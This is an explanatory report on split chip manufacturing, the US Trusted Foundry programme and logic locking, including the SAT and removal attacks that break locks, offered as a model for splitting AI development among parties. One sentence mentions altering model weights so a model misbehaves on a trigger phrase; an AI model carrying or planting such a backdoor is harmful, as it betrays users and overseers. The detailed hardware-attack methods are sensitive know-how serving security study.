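# Split chip manufacturing and design obfuscation as models for dividing up AI development

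## How chips and AI models are made, and who sees the whole design

Split manufacturing and design obfuscation are two families of techniques for making a computer chip in a factory its designer does not fully trust. In split manufacturing, one factory builds the transistors and the lowest wiring, and a second adds the remaining wiring, so the first never receives the complete design. Design obfuscation alters the circuit itself. Its best-known form, logic locking, adds gates that keep the chip from working correctly until the owner loads a secret key. The United States has tried both since 2004, along with a simpler arrangement in which the government clears one manufacturer to see the whole design. Since 2018, AI researchers have built comparable arrangements for neural networks, in which several parties train or run a model but none of them has a usable copy.

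All of these methods change who sees what during production, so it helps to know first who sees what when nobody takes any precautions.

### From specification to finished chip

A chip, or integrated circuit, is a piece of silicon that carries up to billions of transistors (tiny electrical switches) and the wires between them. Production takes four to six months and more than 500 stages, according to *Mapping the Semiconductor Supply Chain* from the Washington think tank CSIS, and no single company or country can perform every role for every kind of chip.

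*An Extensible Framework for Quantifying the Coverage of Defenses Against Untrusted Foundries* (Trippel, Shin and colleagues, 2019) describes the usual steps in designing a chip. Engineers start with a written specification of what the chip must do, then describe its behaviour in a hardware description language such as Verilog, which looks much like a programming language. Software then translates this description into a netlist, a list of the chip's logic gates (small circuits that compute functions such as AND or NOT) and the connections between them. Trippel and colleagues compare this step to compiling a program.

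A netlist records which gates connect to which, but not where they sit on the chip. In the next step, placement and routing, design software gives every gate a position on a grid and finds a path for every wire. The result is the layout, a geometric drawing of every layer of the chip, usually stored as a GDSII file.

Up to this stage the design has stayed with the design house, which rarely works on it alone. Chip companies buy ready-made blocks from outside vendors and, when short of time, hire contractors for parts of the work, such as adding test circuitry or drawing the layout. Rahman, Rahman and colleagues (2019), in *Defense-in-Depth*, point out that such a contractor has complete access to the netlist. The contractor can also use the scan chain, built-in test wiring for reading and setting the chip's internal state.

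The layout then goes to the foundry, the factory that manufactures chips to other companies' designs. The foundry uses it to make a set of masks, which work as stencils for printing the pattern of each layer. It then uses the masks to process wafers, discs of silicon that each hold many copies of the chip. It tests the wafers and ships them to an assembly plant, which cuts them up, packages the good chips and tests them again. Rostami, Koushanfar and Karri note in *A Primer on Hardware Security* that some of the testing often happens at outside facilities. Those facilities handle finished silicon and don't need the layout. However, Raj, Chatterjee and colleagues (2025) write in *Security Enclave Architecture for Heterogeneous Security Primitives for Supply-Chain Attacks* that a dishonest facility could still reverse engineer the chip to steal its identity codes and cryptographic secrets.

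The buyer at the end of the chain has only a working chip and its documentation, but these can be enough to recover the design. Rahman and colleagues describe how a buyer can strip the chip layer by layer, photograph each layer under an electron microscope and rebuild the netlist with existing software. They think researchers have neglected this attacker because many people believe the work costs too much and takes rare expertise.

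### What a foundry can do with a full layout

Most designers hand over their layouts because they cannot afford a factory. Trippel and colleagues cited an estimate of $15–20 billion for a leading-edge plant by 2020. By 2026 the figure could exceed $30 billion, according to Yole Group's market analysis *The global race for semiconductor manufacturing dominance*. "Fabless" companies, which design chips but own no factory, brought in 47% of the world's chip revenue in 2025. TSMC, a Taiwanese foundry, had 68% of the market for manufacturing their chips. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) estimated that the United States does 27% of the world's chip design but only 12% of its wafer fabrication and less than 2% of its assembly, testing and packaging.

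A foundry normally needs the complete layout to make a chip, which gives it several opportunities for abuse. The foundry, or a single employee, can pirate the design by copying all of it or one valuable block. The foundry can also overproduce, running more wafers than the customer ordered and selling the surplus on the grey market, which requires no understanding of the design. Raj and colleagues add that the foundry has no obligation to validate those extra chips properly, so their buyers may get poor parts. Finally, the foundry can reverse engineer the design, working back from the layout to the netlist, and from the netlist to what the circuit does. This is far easier for a foundry than for a buyer with a microscope, since the foundry can extract the netlist directly from the layout file.

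The fourth threat is the hardware Trojan, a malicious change to the chip. A Trojan has a trigger, activated by a rare event, and a payload, which then does the damage, for instance by leaking data or giving an ordinary program administrator rights. Perez and Pagliarini (2020), in *A Survey on Split Manufacturing*, observe that a foundry with the entire layout can easily find the best places for a Trojan. Trippel and colleagues explain that to add one to a finished layout, the attacker must find empty space for the extra gates, run a wire from the payload to an important part of the circuit, and connect the trigger to the payload. The attacker depends on gaps the designer left, because enlarging the chip would reveal the change, and moving existing gates risks disrupting the circuit's timing and missing the delivery date, which is usually about three months away.

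An attacker can insert some Trojans without using gaps in the layout. Designers assemble layouts from standard cells, which are pre-drawn gates supplied by the foundry, and an attacker can swap one cell for another of the same size. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues, 2026) studied electron-microscope images of chips from four manufacturing generations. Every generation had cells that compute different functions but look identical or nearly so, mostly pairs in which one cell gives the opposite output of the other. The researchers used such swaps to build a backdoor into Ibex, a small processor core, that did not show up in images of this kind. They did not examine whether electrical tests would catch the change. One person with access to the files could make the swap without the foundry management's knowledge, and no software update can remove the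 Trojan once the chip is made. Designers can prevent this attack with little overhead by avoiding the look-alike cells.

### Front end and back end

A chip's transistors do all its work and sit in the bottom layer, called the device layer. The layers above contain only wiring. *T-TER* (2019) describes them as several layers of metal wires with insulation between them, joined to neighbouring layers by vertical connections called vias. Engineers number the metal layers from the bottom as M1, M2 and so on, past M10 in many modern chips. The wires in the lower layers are narrow and crowded, and mostly connect parts that are close together. A connection that has to cross the chip tends to go up to one of the upper layers, where the wires are wider, run along it and come down again.

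Factories build the stack from the bottom up, starting with the front end (FEOL, for "front end of line"), followed by the back end (BEOL). In general manufacturing usage, the front end stops at the transistors, before any wiring. Writers on split manufacturing also count the lowest and finest wiring layers as front end, as this report does from here on. Designers can choose where to put the boundary, and Rostami and colleagues use one above the fourth metal layer (M4) as an example. A low boundary cuts through more of the design because, according to Perez and Pagliarini, standard cells typically use two metal layers and memories four or five.

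The front end is the difficult part and needs an advanced factory. The upper layers are thicker and more widely spaced, so an older plant can add them, which makes it practical to divide a chip between two foundries. According to *Protect Your Chip Design Intellectual Property* (Knechtel, Patnaik and Sinanoglu, 2019), the front-end foundry would see a "sea of largely unconnected gates", and the back-end foundry would see long-distance wiring with no gates to attach it to.

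### The parts of a large AI model

Making a large language model takes training data, an architecture, training code and a great deal of computing. The architecture specifies how many layers the network has, how wide they are and what arithmetic each performs. The weights are the numbers that training sets.

Solar Open, a language model from January 2026, has 102.6 billion weights in 48 layers, according to the *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026). Its developers had 480 Nvidia B200 processors and planned to train it in three months on 20 trillion tokens, which are words and word fragments.

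When such a model runs, it first turns each token into a list of numbers, 4,096 of them in Solar Open. Each layer then uses its own weights to turn the lists it receives into new lists of the same length, called activations, which become the input to the next layer. This can be written as $h_l = f_l(h_{l-1}; W_l)$ for layers $l = 1$ to $48$, where $W_l$ is the weights of layer $l$ and $h_l$ is its activations. The weights stay fixed once training ends, but the model computes new activations for every input. After the last layer, the model converts the final list into a probability for each possible next token.

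A layer's weights take up far more space than the output it passes to the next layer. Solar Open averages about two billion weights per layer, or some 4 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. Each layer passes 4,096 numbers per token to the next, about 8 kilobytes. Dividing a model between two computers therefore requires sending the least data when the split falls between layers.

Solar Open is a mixture-of-experts model, so it uses only about 12 billion of its weights on any given token. Its layers contain 128 sub-networks called experts, and a routing function picks eight of them for each token, alongside one that always runs. *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) calls this the main way production systems increase a model's capacity without a matching rise in the cost of running it. The operator still has to keep all the experts available, since the next token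 may need different ones.

Training starts from random weights. The training code repeatedly feeds text to the model, measures how badly it predicted each next token and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) lists six training stages for a 16-billion-weight model, from pre-training on general text through supervised fine-tuning on chosen examples to reinforcement learning, which adjusts the weights using rewards for the model's own attempts. Every stage changes the weights, so whoever runs the last one ends up with the finished model.

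Large models do not fit on one processor. *Scalable Pretraining of Large Mixture of Experts Language Models* (2026) describes a 220-billion-weight model trained on 256 nodes (separate computers) of the Aurora supercomputer. The researchers divided its layers into eight consecutive blocks and placed each block on a different node, a technique called pipeline parallelism. Within each node, they spread the experts over 12 processors. Each copy of the model occupied eight nodes, and no node held all of it. They did this for scale, not secrecy, and one team controlled all the nodes. Splitting a model this way is a security measure only if the machines belong to different owners.

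The developer's staff can usually access everything. A cloud company that rents out the machines has the weights in its computers' memory and can read them unless a trusted execution environment, a protected area of the processor, prevents it. A customer who uses the model over the internet sees only inputs and outputs. An "open-weight" release lets anyone download the weights, and a "fully open" one such as Instella-MoE also includes what is needed to reproduce the training.

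### What it means to hold the whole

The whole design of a chip is its complete layout. The netlist is nearly equivalent, because software can produce a new layout from it. A thief who steals either one still needs a foundry, masks, wafers and months of processing to turn it into a working chip, and has to manufacture each additional chip as well. Someone who steals one finished chip can use only that chip, unless they reverse engineer it.

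A complete AI model consists of its weights, its architecture and a few small supporting files. At two bytes per weight, Solar Open takes up about 205 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Anyone who has the files can run the model on rented machines the same day, train it further or pass it on, and another copy costs almost nothing. A stolen chip layout is more like stolen training data and code, because the thief still has to make the product, which is very expensive. This comparison follows from how chips and models are made, but it does not appear in the chip literature or the AI reports.

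### Threat models, oracles and two kinds of protection

A threat model specifies who the attacker is, what they hold and what they want. Trippel and colleagues, for example, trust everyone who designs the chip or tests it afterwards. Their attacker works at the foundry, holds the layout and wants to add a Trojan. *CIPHR* (2026), a proposal for hiding parts of a design, assumes "zero trust", meaning that any company in the supply chain could be compromised. A defence that succeeds under the first model may fail under the second. Assuming the worst about everybody does not help either, because Dorschel and colleagues say that no practical defence exists against an attacker without limits. They therefore assume an attacker who can only swap cells.

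An oracle is a working copy of the protected chip or model that an attacker can query with chosen inputs. For example, a rival can buy a chip, feed it signals and check the outputs against a guess about its design. Someone who sends thousands of questions to a public chatbot to imitate it is also using an oracle. Whether an attacker has one depends on the product. Knechtel and colleagues note that researchers studying split manufacturing usually assume that customers are trustworthy and that nobody has made the chip before, so the attacker has no copy to query.

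Confidentiality means keeping a design secret, and integrity means keeping it free of tampering. A foundry employee who copies the layout of a radar processor breaches its confidentiality even if every chip delivered is perfect. *Propelling Innovation to Defeat Data-Leakage Hardware Trojans* (2024) calls a lost secret "irrecoverable". The design of Ibex, the processor core in Dorschel and colleagues' experiment, is public, so there is nothing to steal, but a foundry that inserts a backdoor still breaches its integrity. Copying an AI model's weights breaches its confidentiality, and altering them so that the model misbehaves whenever its input contains a certain phrase breaches its integrity. An owner who kept the original file can detect the alteration by comparing the two copies bit by bit. A chip is harder to check because the detailed inspection that Dorschel and colleagues describe usually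 destroys it, so the chips that go into service are not the ones that anybody examined.

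## The Trusted Foundry, 2004 to 2015: one cleared manufacturer sees everything

The US government's first approach was to choose one foundry carefully and let it see the whole layout. Under the Trusted Foundry Program, which began in 2004, IBM made custom chips for the military and the intelligence agencies at American plants, using staff with security clearances. Designers did not have to change their chips to protect them. The programme ran into trouble in 2015, when IBM sold the plants to a foreign-owned company.

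### Why the Pentagon wanted a trusted factory

The National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, used to have its own chip plant, the Special Processing Laboratory. The NSA opened it in 1990, and the chipmaker National Semiconductor ran it, according to the Potomac Institute's *A Recent History of US Semiconductor Policy, 1980-2025* (2025). For less sensitive chips, the military could use any of several American manufacturers.

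By the early 2000s the NSA's plant had fallen behind. Updating it would have cost an initial $1.7 billion, more than the agency could afford, according to the Department of Defense's budget request for the Trusted Foundry, *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2005). Meanwhile, commercial production was moving to East Asia. A statement in the Congressional Record (2003) warned that the United States would eventually lose reliable access to high-end chips from trusted sources.

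The Defense Science Board, a committee of outside advisers to the Secretary of Defense, had been studying the problem since at least 1987, when it published *Defense Semiconductor Dependency*. It returned to the subject in *High Performance Microchip Supply* (2005). The board expected the world to have 59 plants using the newest, 300-millimetre wafers by the end of 2005, only 16 of them in the United States. Most of those 16 made only memory or microprocessors, which left one plant, or at most three, that could make custom chips for the Pentagon.

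The board feared that foreign production would expose classified designs and let adversaries insert Trojans. It added that a foundry could drastically shorten a chip's life by slightly changing the manufacturing process or the spacing of the lines. An earthquake in Taiwan, or a war over it, could also cut off supply. The board wrote that "trust cannot be added to integrated circuits after fabrication" because neither electrical testing nor reverse engineering could reliably find a malicious change.

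### The contract with IBM

In October 2003 the Deputy Secretary of Defense, Paul Wolfowitz, issued a Defense Trusted Integrated Circuits Strategy for the chips in national security systems. In January 2004 Michael Wynne, the Pentagon's acting head of acquisition, defined trust as confidence that such systems can be kept secure "by assessing the integrity of the people and processes" behind their critical parts. Under this definition, the government assesses the manufacturer rather than each chip. The definition appears on an archived web page of the Trusted Access Program Office, which the NSA set up to manage the new arrangement.

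The office signed a contract with IBM, the only US-owned company that could meet the government's needs for advanced chips, according to *Trusted Defense Microelectronics* (Mak, 2015). This was testimony to a House subcommittee by Marie Mak, a director at the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress.

Accounts differ on when the programme began. Mak puts it in 2004, as does an Air Force official's summary in the National Academies' *Optimizing the Air Force Acquisition Strategy of Secure and Reliable Electronic Components* (2016). A Pentagon official told the same House subcommittee that the foundry had served the government since 2003, while a 2023 Air Force review traces the programme to IBM's sale of its plants. Documents from the time rule out the review's account. The head of the Trusted Access Program Office briefed the Defense Science Board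 in May 2004, and the Pentagon's budget request of February 2005 describes a contract the NSA had already negotiated with IBM. The 2003 date may come from Wolfowitz's strategy, or from the government's fiscal year 2004, which began in October 2003. The Air Force review probably confuses the Trusted Foundry with a later programme, Trusted and Assured Microelectronics. According to NAVSEA, the Navy's Sea Systems Command, the Pentagon created that programme because of the sale.

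The contract was "take or pay". Each year the government paid a fixed sum for a set amount of work, which included prototype runs, production runs and the use of ready-made design blocks. It could trade one kind of work for another, but lost whatever it had not used by the end of the year. The government could renew the contract annually through fiscal year 2013. The Pentagon's own budget request was $30 million for the programme's first year, and it planned to spend $42–44 million a year from 2007. A note in the request implies that the NSA was to contribute the same amounts.

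In return, the government got access to IBM's most advanced manufacturing processes, even for orders too small to interest a commercial foundry. The price included a certain number of rush jobs. Any programme with a government sponsor could use the plants for designs classified up to Secret. IBM would run each process only while it made commercial sense, typically about ten years, and had to give two years' notice before retiring one so that customers could place a last order. The contract did not oblige IBM to stay in the chip business.

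### What accreditation demands

IBM's plants needed some alterations before they could handle classified work. The 2005 budget request included money for secure communications equipment and building modifications at Burlington, Vermont, and then at East Fishkill, New York. IBM also needed clearances for the staff who would handle the chips. The Defense Science Board noted that a more automated plant needs fewer cleared people. Unclassified parts went through the same accountability controls as classified ones, to make sure the plant had made them as expected.

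According to the board, the programme protected only fabrication at the foundry. The board thought the earlier stages were riskier, because the people who design a chip or make its masks work directly with the design files. It recommended more trusted foundries, and frequent peer review of designs to catch unwanted additions.

In 2006 the Pentagon began to accredit other companies through the Defense Microelectronics Activity (DMEA), and the Trusted Foundry Program became the "trusted supplier program". According to Department of Defense budget papers, DMEA's main task is to supply old types of chip that commercial manufacturers no longer make. It also operates the department's only foundry. The NSA continued to manage the IBM contract through the Trusted Access Program Office. The National Academies record that DMEA was that office's sole manager by 2016.

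To become accredited, a company needs security clearances for its premises and staff. Kristen Baldwin, the Pentagon official responsible for systems engineering, described the other requirements at the hearing, which is transcribed in the House Armed Services Committee's *Assessing DOD's Assured Access to Microelectronics* (2015). The company must show an unbroken chain of custody for the parts and have procedures to prevent anyone from modifying the design, deliberately or by accident. It must also protect design information from reverse engineering and guard against interruptions in supply. DMEA inspects the company to check that it meets these requirements.

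These rules reduce the number of people who could copy or alter a design and make it easier to trace what they did, but a cleared employee with access to the layout could still copy it or swap one look-alike cell for another.

Accreditation covers design, mask making, fabrication, packaging and testing. Since 2012 the Pentagon has required its programmes to use accredited suppliers for chips custom-made for military use. The rule does not cover ordinary commercial chips, which make up much of the electronics in weapons. Brett Hamilton, a Navy engineer who testified alongside Baldwin, said the Navy buys "racks and racks" of commercial circuit boards. He also said designing a custom chip for the newest processes cost over $300 million, which few military programmes could afford. Many programmes instead use field-programmable gate arrays, which are commercial chips that the buyer configures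 after manufacture, and all of these came from foreign plants.

### One supplier and a small customer

By August 2014 the Pentagon had accredited 63 suppliers besides IBM, 15 of which could fabricate chips. Industry officials told GAO that military programmes hardly used them, mainly because they did not have the same technologies as IBM.

Engineers label each generation of chip technology with a length in nanometres (billionths of a metre), and smaller numbers mean newer technology. In 2005 the Defense Science Board put the leading edge at 90 nanometres. In 2015 Hamilton put it at 10, but GAO found that none of the other accredited suppliers offered anything below 90.

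Old technology was good enough for many weapons. In an incomplete survey that the board cited, the custom chips in the F-22 fighter, the Apache helicopter and the M-1 tank generally had features no smaller than 900 nanometres, a 1980s technology. The most advanced chips mattered for secure communications, signal processing and the development of new systems, and IBM was the government's only supplier of them.

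The Pentagon was also too small a customer to influence the industry. The board estimated that military demand had fallen from 7% of the world chip market in the 1970s to 1–2% in 2004, or roughly $3.6 billion out of $214 billion. Most of that went on standard parts. Perhaps $300–400 million went on custom chips, and the board thought that figure was probably too high. By 2015 the government was spending about $65 million a year on trusted services from all suppliers. The chips cost about what a commercial customer would have paid for an equally small order, but one small chip on an advanced process still cost over $3,300 per unit.

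The board had called the Trusted Foundry a good start but "only a temporary measure". In the long run, it wanted new manufacturing methods that would make small orders economical. It also saw the risk of relying on a single company. At the time, the Pentagon was planning surveys to find more suppliers of leading-edge chips. When the contract came up for competition again, IBM was the only bidder.

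### The sale to GlobalFoundries

In October 2014 IBM announced that it would transfer its chip manufacturing business to GlobalFoundries, a US-based company owned by the government of Abu Dhabi through an investment fund. The sale went through in July 2015. Andre Gudger, the Pentagon's acting head of industrial base policy, said that IBM had expected to lose $750 million a year if it kept the business. The government's entire spending on trusted services was less than a tenth of that.

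The planned change of ownership voided both plants' security clearances, according to the Air Force official in the National Academies volume. The buildings, the machines and many of the staff stayed the same, but the government had cleared them as part of an American-owned company. DMEA gave GlobalFoundries an interim accreditation. The Defense Security Service, which oversees contractors that handle secrets, also granted an interim clearance but imposed extra rules on visitors, exports and joint work with other companies. A unit still part of IBM continued to supervise security at the plants.

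GAO mainly criticised the Pentagon for concentrating on confidentiality and integrity while neglecting the risk of depending on a single supplier. Mak found no near-term alternative to the former IBM plants. In a written answer after the hearing, she said the Pentagon had known about the risk for about a decade but did not begin to assess it until IBM announced the sale. Defence contractors had told GAO that redesigning their chips for another supplier, if one existed, would take years and cost at least millions of dollars.

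Subcommittee members asked why the contract had not prevented the sale. Baldwin explained that it was a one-year contract with ten one-year options. Jackie Speier, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, replied, "Oh, that is really smart, isn't it?" Baldwin said that IBM would not agree to anything longer. Gudger added that the Pentagon had no legal power to keep a company in a business that was losing money.

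That reply explains why the government could not stop IBM from leaving, but not why it had prepared so little for the possibility. In 2015 Intel and Samsung also made advanced chips in the United States, but neither belonged to the programme. The Pentagon estimated that another domestic source for chips of 45 to 65 nanometres would cost between $500 million and $2 billion to set up. Even if it might reasonably have decided not to spend that much, it could have paid for redesigns or stockpiled critical chips before the sale. It did not ask its departments to budget for "lifetime buys", purchases of all the chips a system would ever need, until November 2015.

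An AI developer cleared to hold a complete model could create the same dependence, though none of the witnesses made this comparison. Vetting controls how a company handles the weights, but not whether it stays in business or who buys it.

Gudger told the subcommittee that losing the plants would cost the Defense Department alone more than $1 billion. The Pentagon's later written answer put the cost in the hundreds of millions. According to that answer, 139 government programmes used the plants and 120 of them needed trusted services.

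The witnesses also disagreed about how long access would last. Gudger was confident of access until 2017 because GlobalFoundries had taken over IBM's contract, but Mak was not convinced it would last another year. Gudger turned out to be right on this point. In June 2016 GlobalFoundries won a seven-year contract for the same two plants, according to Vermont Public's *GlobalFoundries Secures a Contract With the Pentagon* (2016).

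By then, however, the Pentagon no longer wanted to rely on a single cleared manufacturer. Baldwin had told the subcommittee that the Pentagon needed ways to use commercial foundries without exposing its designs, and that one line of research was to make the parts of a chip in different places. At the National Academies workshop in March 2016, Kerry Bernstein of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, said the trusted foundry era was over for advanced chips. The Defense Science Board had suggested in 2005 that designers might hide a chip's real function "in a sea of confusing logic" if the military ever had to use an untrusted foundry.

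## Hiding a chip's function behind a key, 2008 to 2026

Logic locking is meant to let a chip designer use a foundry without having to trust it. The foundry receives the complete layout but not the secret key that makes the chip work, so any surplus chips it makes should be useless. If the lock held, the Pentagon could send its designs to commercial foundries without requiring security clearances for their staff.

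### The first locked chips

Roy, Koushanfar and Markov published the first scheme, EPIC (Ending Piracy of Integrated Circuits), in 2008. It places XOR and XNOR gates on randomly chosen wires inside the circuit. Each of these key gates takes the wire's original signal and one bit of the key as inputs. An XOR gate passes the signal unchanged if the key bit is 0 and inverts it if the bit is 1. An XNOR gate does the reverse. A wrong key bit therefore inverts the signal on its wire, and the chip miscalculates.

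The smallest example is a circuit that computes $a$ AND $b$, with one XOR gate added at the output:

$$y = (a \text{ AND } b) \text{ XOR } k$$

The correct key is $k = 0$, and $k = 1$ inverts every output. Suppose an attacker has this netlist and a working chip that already holds the key. They set $a = b = 1$, and the chip outputs 1. The netlist gives 1 if $k = 0$ and 0 if $k = 1$, so this one query reveals that the whole key is $k = 0$. Real keys are much longer, and a 128-bit key has $2^{128}$ possible values, too many to try one at a time.

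The designer also has to get the key into genuine chips without showing it to the foundry. Engels, Hoffmann and Paar point out in *A critical view on the real-world security of logic locking* (2022) that almost every scheme uses one key for all chips of a design, so a single leak could unlock them all. EPIC deals with this by having each chip generate its own pair of cryptographic keys when it first powers up. The designer encrypts the locking key so that only that chip can decrypt it, and signs the message so that the chip can check who sent it. The designer can then unlock chips remotely, one by one. The first version of this protocol had an error that let an attacker retrieve the locking key. Maes and colleagues published the attack in 2009, and EPIC's inventors corrected the protocol in 2010.

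### The SAT attack

In 2012 Rajendran and colleagues showed how to find a key one bit at a time, using software meant for detecting faulty chips. For each key bit, the software looks for an input that carries the bit's effect to an output. Running that input on a working chip then reveals the bit's value. In *Logic Locking*, Guin and Subramanyan (2019) describe how to prevent this by placing the key gates so that they interfere with one another and no input exposes one bit on its own.

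Subramanyan, Ray and Malik (2015), in *Evaluating the security of logic encryption algorithms*, got round this by testing whole keys instead of single bits. Their attacker needs the locked netlist, which a foundry can extract from the layout, and an oracle, such as a working chip bought on the open market. Zhou, Jiang and Kong, in *CycSAT*, note that the attacker also needs access to the scan chain, because almost all commercial chips have internal memory.

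The attack relies on a SAT solver, a program that takes a logical formula and either finds values that make it true or proves that none exist. A formula with $n$ variables has $2^n$ possible combinations of values, but modern solvers regularly handle practical problems with millions of variables. Software can turn any circuit into such a formula by giving each gate's output its own variable. Write $C(X, K, Y)$ for the formula that is true when the locked circuit, given input $X$ and key $K$, produces output $Y$. The attack then goes as follows:

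1. The attacker asks the solver for one input and two keys that give different outputs, which means satisfying $C(X, K_1, Y_1) \land C(X, K_2, Y_2) \land (Y_1 \neq Y_2)$. At least one of the two keys must be wrong.
2. The attacker applies that input to the working chip and records the output.
3. The attacker adds a condition to the formula: any key still under consideration must produce the recorded output for that input. This discards every key that the answer refutes, whether or not the solver had picked it.
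4. The attacker repeats these steps until the solver proves that no input can separate the remaining keys. Any of them will then unlock the chip.

A circuit with two key bits shows why the choice of input matters. Let $y = ((a \text{ XOR } k_1) \text{ AND } b) \text{ XOR } k_2$, with both correct bits equal to 0. The attacker first tries $a = b = 0$, and the chip outputs 0. Both keys with $k_2 = 1$ would give 1, so this query rules out two of the four keys. The remaining two differ only in $k_1$ and give the same output whenever $b = 0$, so the solver picks an input with $b = 1$. At $a = b = 1$ the chip outputs 1, which rules out $k_1 = 1$ and leaves the correct key.

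Zhou and colleagues explain that the attack is fast because many of the chosen inputs rule out many wrong keys at once. If every query removed half of the remaining keys, a 128-bit key would take 128 queries. Zhong and Guin (2022), in *Complexity Analysis of the SAT Attack on Logic Locking*, found that for ordinary locking the number of queries grows in proportion to the key's length, not exponentially.

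Subramanyan and colleagues tried the attack on six published schemes and found all six vulnerable. They recovered the design in 418 of 441 locked circuits, or 95%. Yasin, Mazumdar and colleagues wrote in *Security analysis of Anti-SAT* that the attack broke every existing technique "within few hours".

The SAT attack also works against camouflaging, in which a designer uses gates that look identical under a microscope but compute different functions. Camouflaging makes reverse engineering harder for a buyer, but it cannot hide the design from the foundry, which has to know what each gate is to make it. Zhou and colleagues explain that an attacker can treat the possible identities of each gate as the values of an unknown key and run the SAT attack to find it. Other researchers have since used the attack on split layouts.

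### One wrong key per query

A small test circuit called c2670 resisted attack longer than any other in the 2015 experiments, even though the test set included multipliers and an encryption circuit. Guin and Subramanyan attribute this to a tree of AND gates in its logic. Such a tree outputs 1 only when all its inputs are 1, so most queries reveal very little about a key attached to it.

Two defences from 2016, SARLock and Anti-SAT, add a structure of this kind on purpose. SARLock flips the chip's output when the input matches the key, unless the key is the correct one. With a three-bit key, each of the seven wrong keys gives a wrong output for just one of the eight possible inputs, and that input is different for each key. A query can therefore rule out only one wrong key, so finding an $n$-bit key can take about $2^n$ queries. At a billion queries a second, finding a 64-bit key would take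 up to 585 years.

Unfortunately, a wrong key now barely affects how the chip works. With a 64-bit SARLock key, a chip with a wrong key gives the wrong output for only one in about 18 billion billion inputs. A foundry could load any random key into its surplus chips and sell them, and buyers would probably never notice.

A simple calculation shows why it is hard to avoid this trade-off. Suppose every wrong key spoils at least a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the outputs. A random query then exposes any given wrong key with probability at least $\varepsilon$. After $m$ random queries, the expected number of wrong keys left is at most

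$$2^n (1 - \varepsilon)^m$$

For a 128-bit key and $\varepsilon$ of 1%, about 9,000 queries bring this number below one. The attacker must still compute which key fits the working chip's answers, which may be slow, but those answers already contain enough information. *On the Impossibility of Approximation-Resilient Circuit Locking* (Shamsi, Pan and Jin, 2019) used learning theory to prove a limit of this kind for large classes of circuits. *Robust and Attack Resilient Logic Locking with a High Application-Level Impact* (2021) tries to make a few errors more disruptive by placing them on inputs that matter to the software running on the chip.

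Designers first responded by combining SARLock or Anti-SAT with ordinary locking, so that a wrong key would spoil many outputs and finding the exact key would still take exponentially many queries. Shen and Zhou defeated this combination in *Double DIP* by having the solver look for inputs that each rule out at least two keys. SARLock alone has no such inputs, so the solver works on the ordinary part of the lock. Another attack, AppSAT, runs the usual procedure for a while, then tests the best key so far on random inputs and stops if the outputs look right. Both attacks can produce a slightly wrong key, which is good enough for selling pirated chips.

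### Removing the lock

An attacker can also find the lock in the netlist and delete it, without needing a working chip. The AND trees in Anti-SAT make this easy. If two signals each equal 1 half of the time, an AND gate that combines them outputs 1 a quarter of the time. With four such signals the probability is one in 16, and with 64 it is practically zero. The attacker calculates this probability for every wire, looks for one that almost never changes and replaces it with a constant.

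Stripped-functionality logic locking, or SFLL (2017), was a response to removal attacks. The designer alters the original circuit so that it gives wrong outputs for a secret set of inputs. A separate restore unit uses the key to recognise those inputs and correct the outputs. Anyone who deletes the restore unit is left with a faulty circuit. The designer can also choose how many inputs produce wrong outputs, for example all those that differ from the secret key in exactly $h$ bits.

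But the foundry has the altered circuit, and the alteration depends on the secret. In 2019 Sirone and Subramanyan published FALL, an attack that uses the altered part's mathematical properties to find it and work out the key. Engels and colleagues report that FALL succeeds without an oracle in about 90% of cases, and that another team unlocked SFLL within minutes. Guin and Subramanyan concluded in 2019 that "no published locking algorithm that is known to be secure exists".

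Researchers also broke later schemes. A key of all zeros or all ones could unlock CAS-Lock. *Hide & Seek* (2022) describes attacks that recover keys from 14 techniques whose designers had called them provably secure. The attacks exploit flaws in how the hardware implements each technique, not in the underlying algorithm.

Some designers tried to make the locked circuit harder for the solver to handle instead of limiting what each query reveals. One team added feedback loops to the circuit and called the result "SAT-unresolvable". Zhou and colleagues broke it by adding a condition that the correct key must leave no loops. They suspected that the inventors either never tried the original attack or were misled by its published software, which starts by sorting the gates into order and never finishes if the circuit contains a loop. Full-Lock, another scheme meant to be too hard for the solver,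 failed when researchers found better ways to write the locked circuit as a formula. Circuits that had gone unsolved for 15 days could then be solved in seconds. *Removal of SAT-Hard Instances in Logic Obfuscation Through Inference of Functionality* (McDaniel, Zuzak and Srivastava, 2024) later presented another efficient attack on Full-Lock.

### Attacks without a working chip

The SAT attack is less of a threat to chips that never go on sale. Engels and colleagues note that an attacker may find it nearly impossible to get an unlocked military chip. The Pentagon therefore has more reason to worry about attacks that need only the layout. *Revisiting Logic Encryption* (Karn, Mankali and colleagues, 2025) reports that such attacks now dominate the research.

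If a designer inserts EPIC's key gates without disguising them, every XOR gate means a key bit of 0 and every XNOR gate means a 1, so anyone can read the key off the netlist. Designers relied on their software to disguise the gates by merging them with neighbouring gates. But the software makes the same changes every time, and only close to each key gate, so a machine-learning model can learn the patterns. An attack called SCOPE needs no training. It sets a key bit to 0 and then to 1, uses design software to simplify the circuit each time, and compares the results. A wrong value often makes some logic redundant, which gives a smaller circuit.

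To remove these clues, some designers switched to multiplexers, gates that pass on one of two inputs. The key selects between the real wire and a decoy, and neither setting is more likely to be right. MuxLink, a machine-learning attack, predicts which connection is real from the surrounding circuit, and Karn and colleagues report accuracy of up to 100%. An attacker may not even need the key, because another program, GNN-RE, can recognise what a block does, such as addition, while the circuit is still locked.

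Karn and colleagues propose encrypting the circuit itself. They rebuild it from only NAND and NOR gates, write the gates as a string of zeros and ones, encrypt the string with the standard cipher AES, and turn the result back into gates. The encrypted circuit computes something meaningless, so they add a correction circuit that restores the right outputs. In their tests, which covered only attackers without an oracle, the scheme did better than earlier ones.

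Their equations point to a serious weakness, though. The layout contains both the encrypted circuit and the correction circuit, and the key has just two bits per output, which control only whether signals are inverted. A wrong key therefore leaves each output either always right or always inverted. A foundry could simulate the chip with any key and learn its function apart from those inversions. One query to a working chip would then reveal which outputs were inverted, as in the example with $a$ AND $b$.

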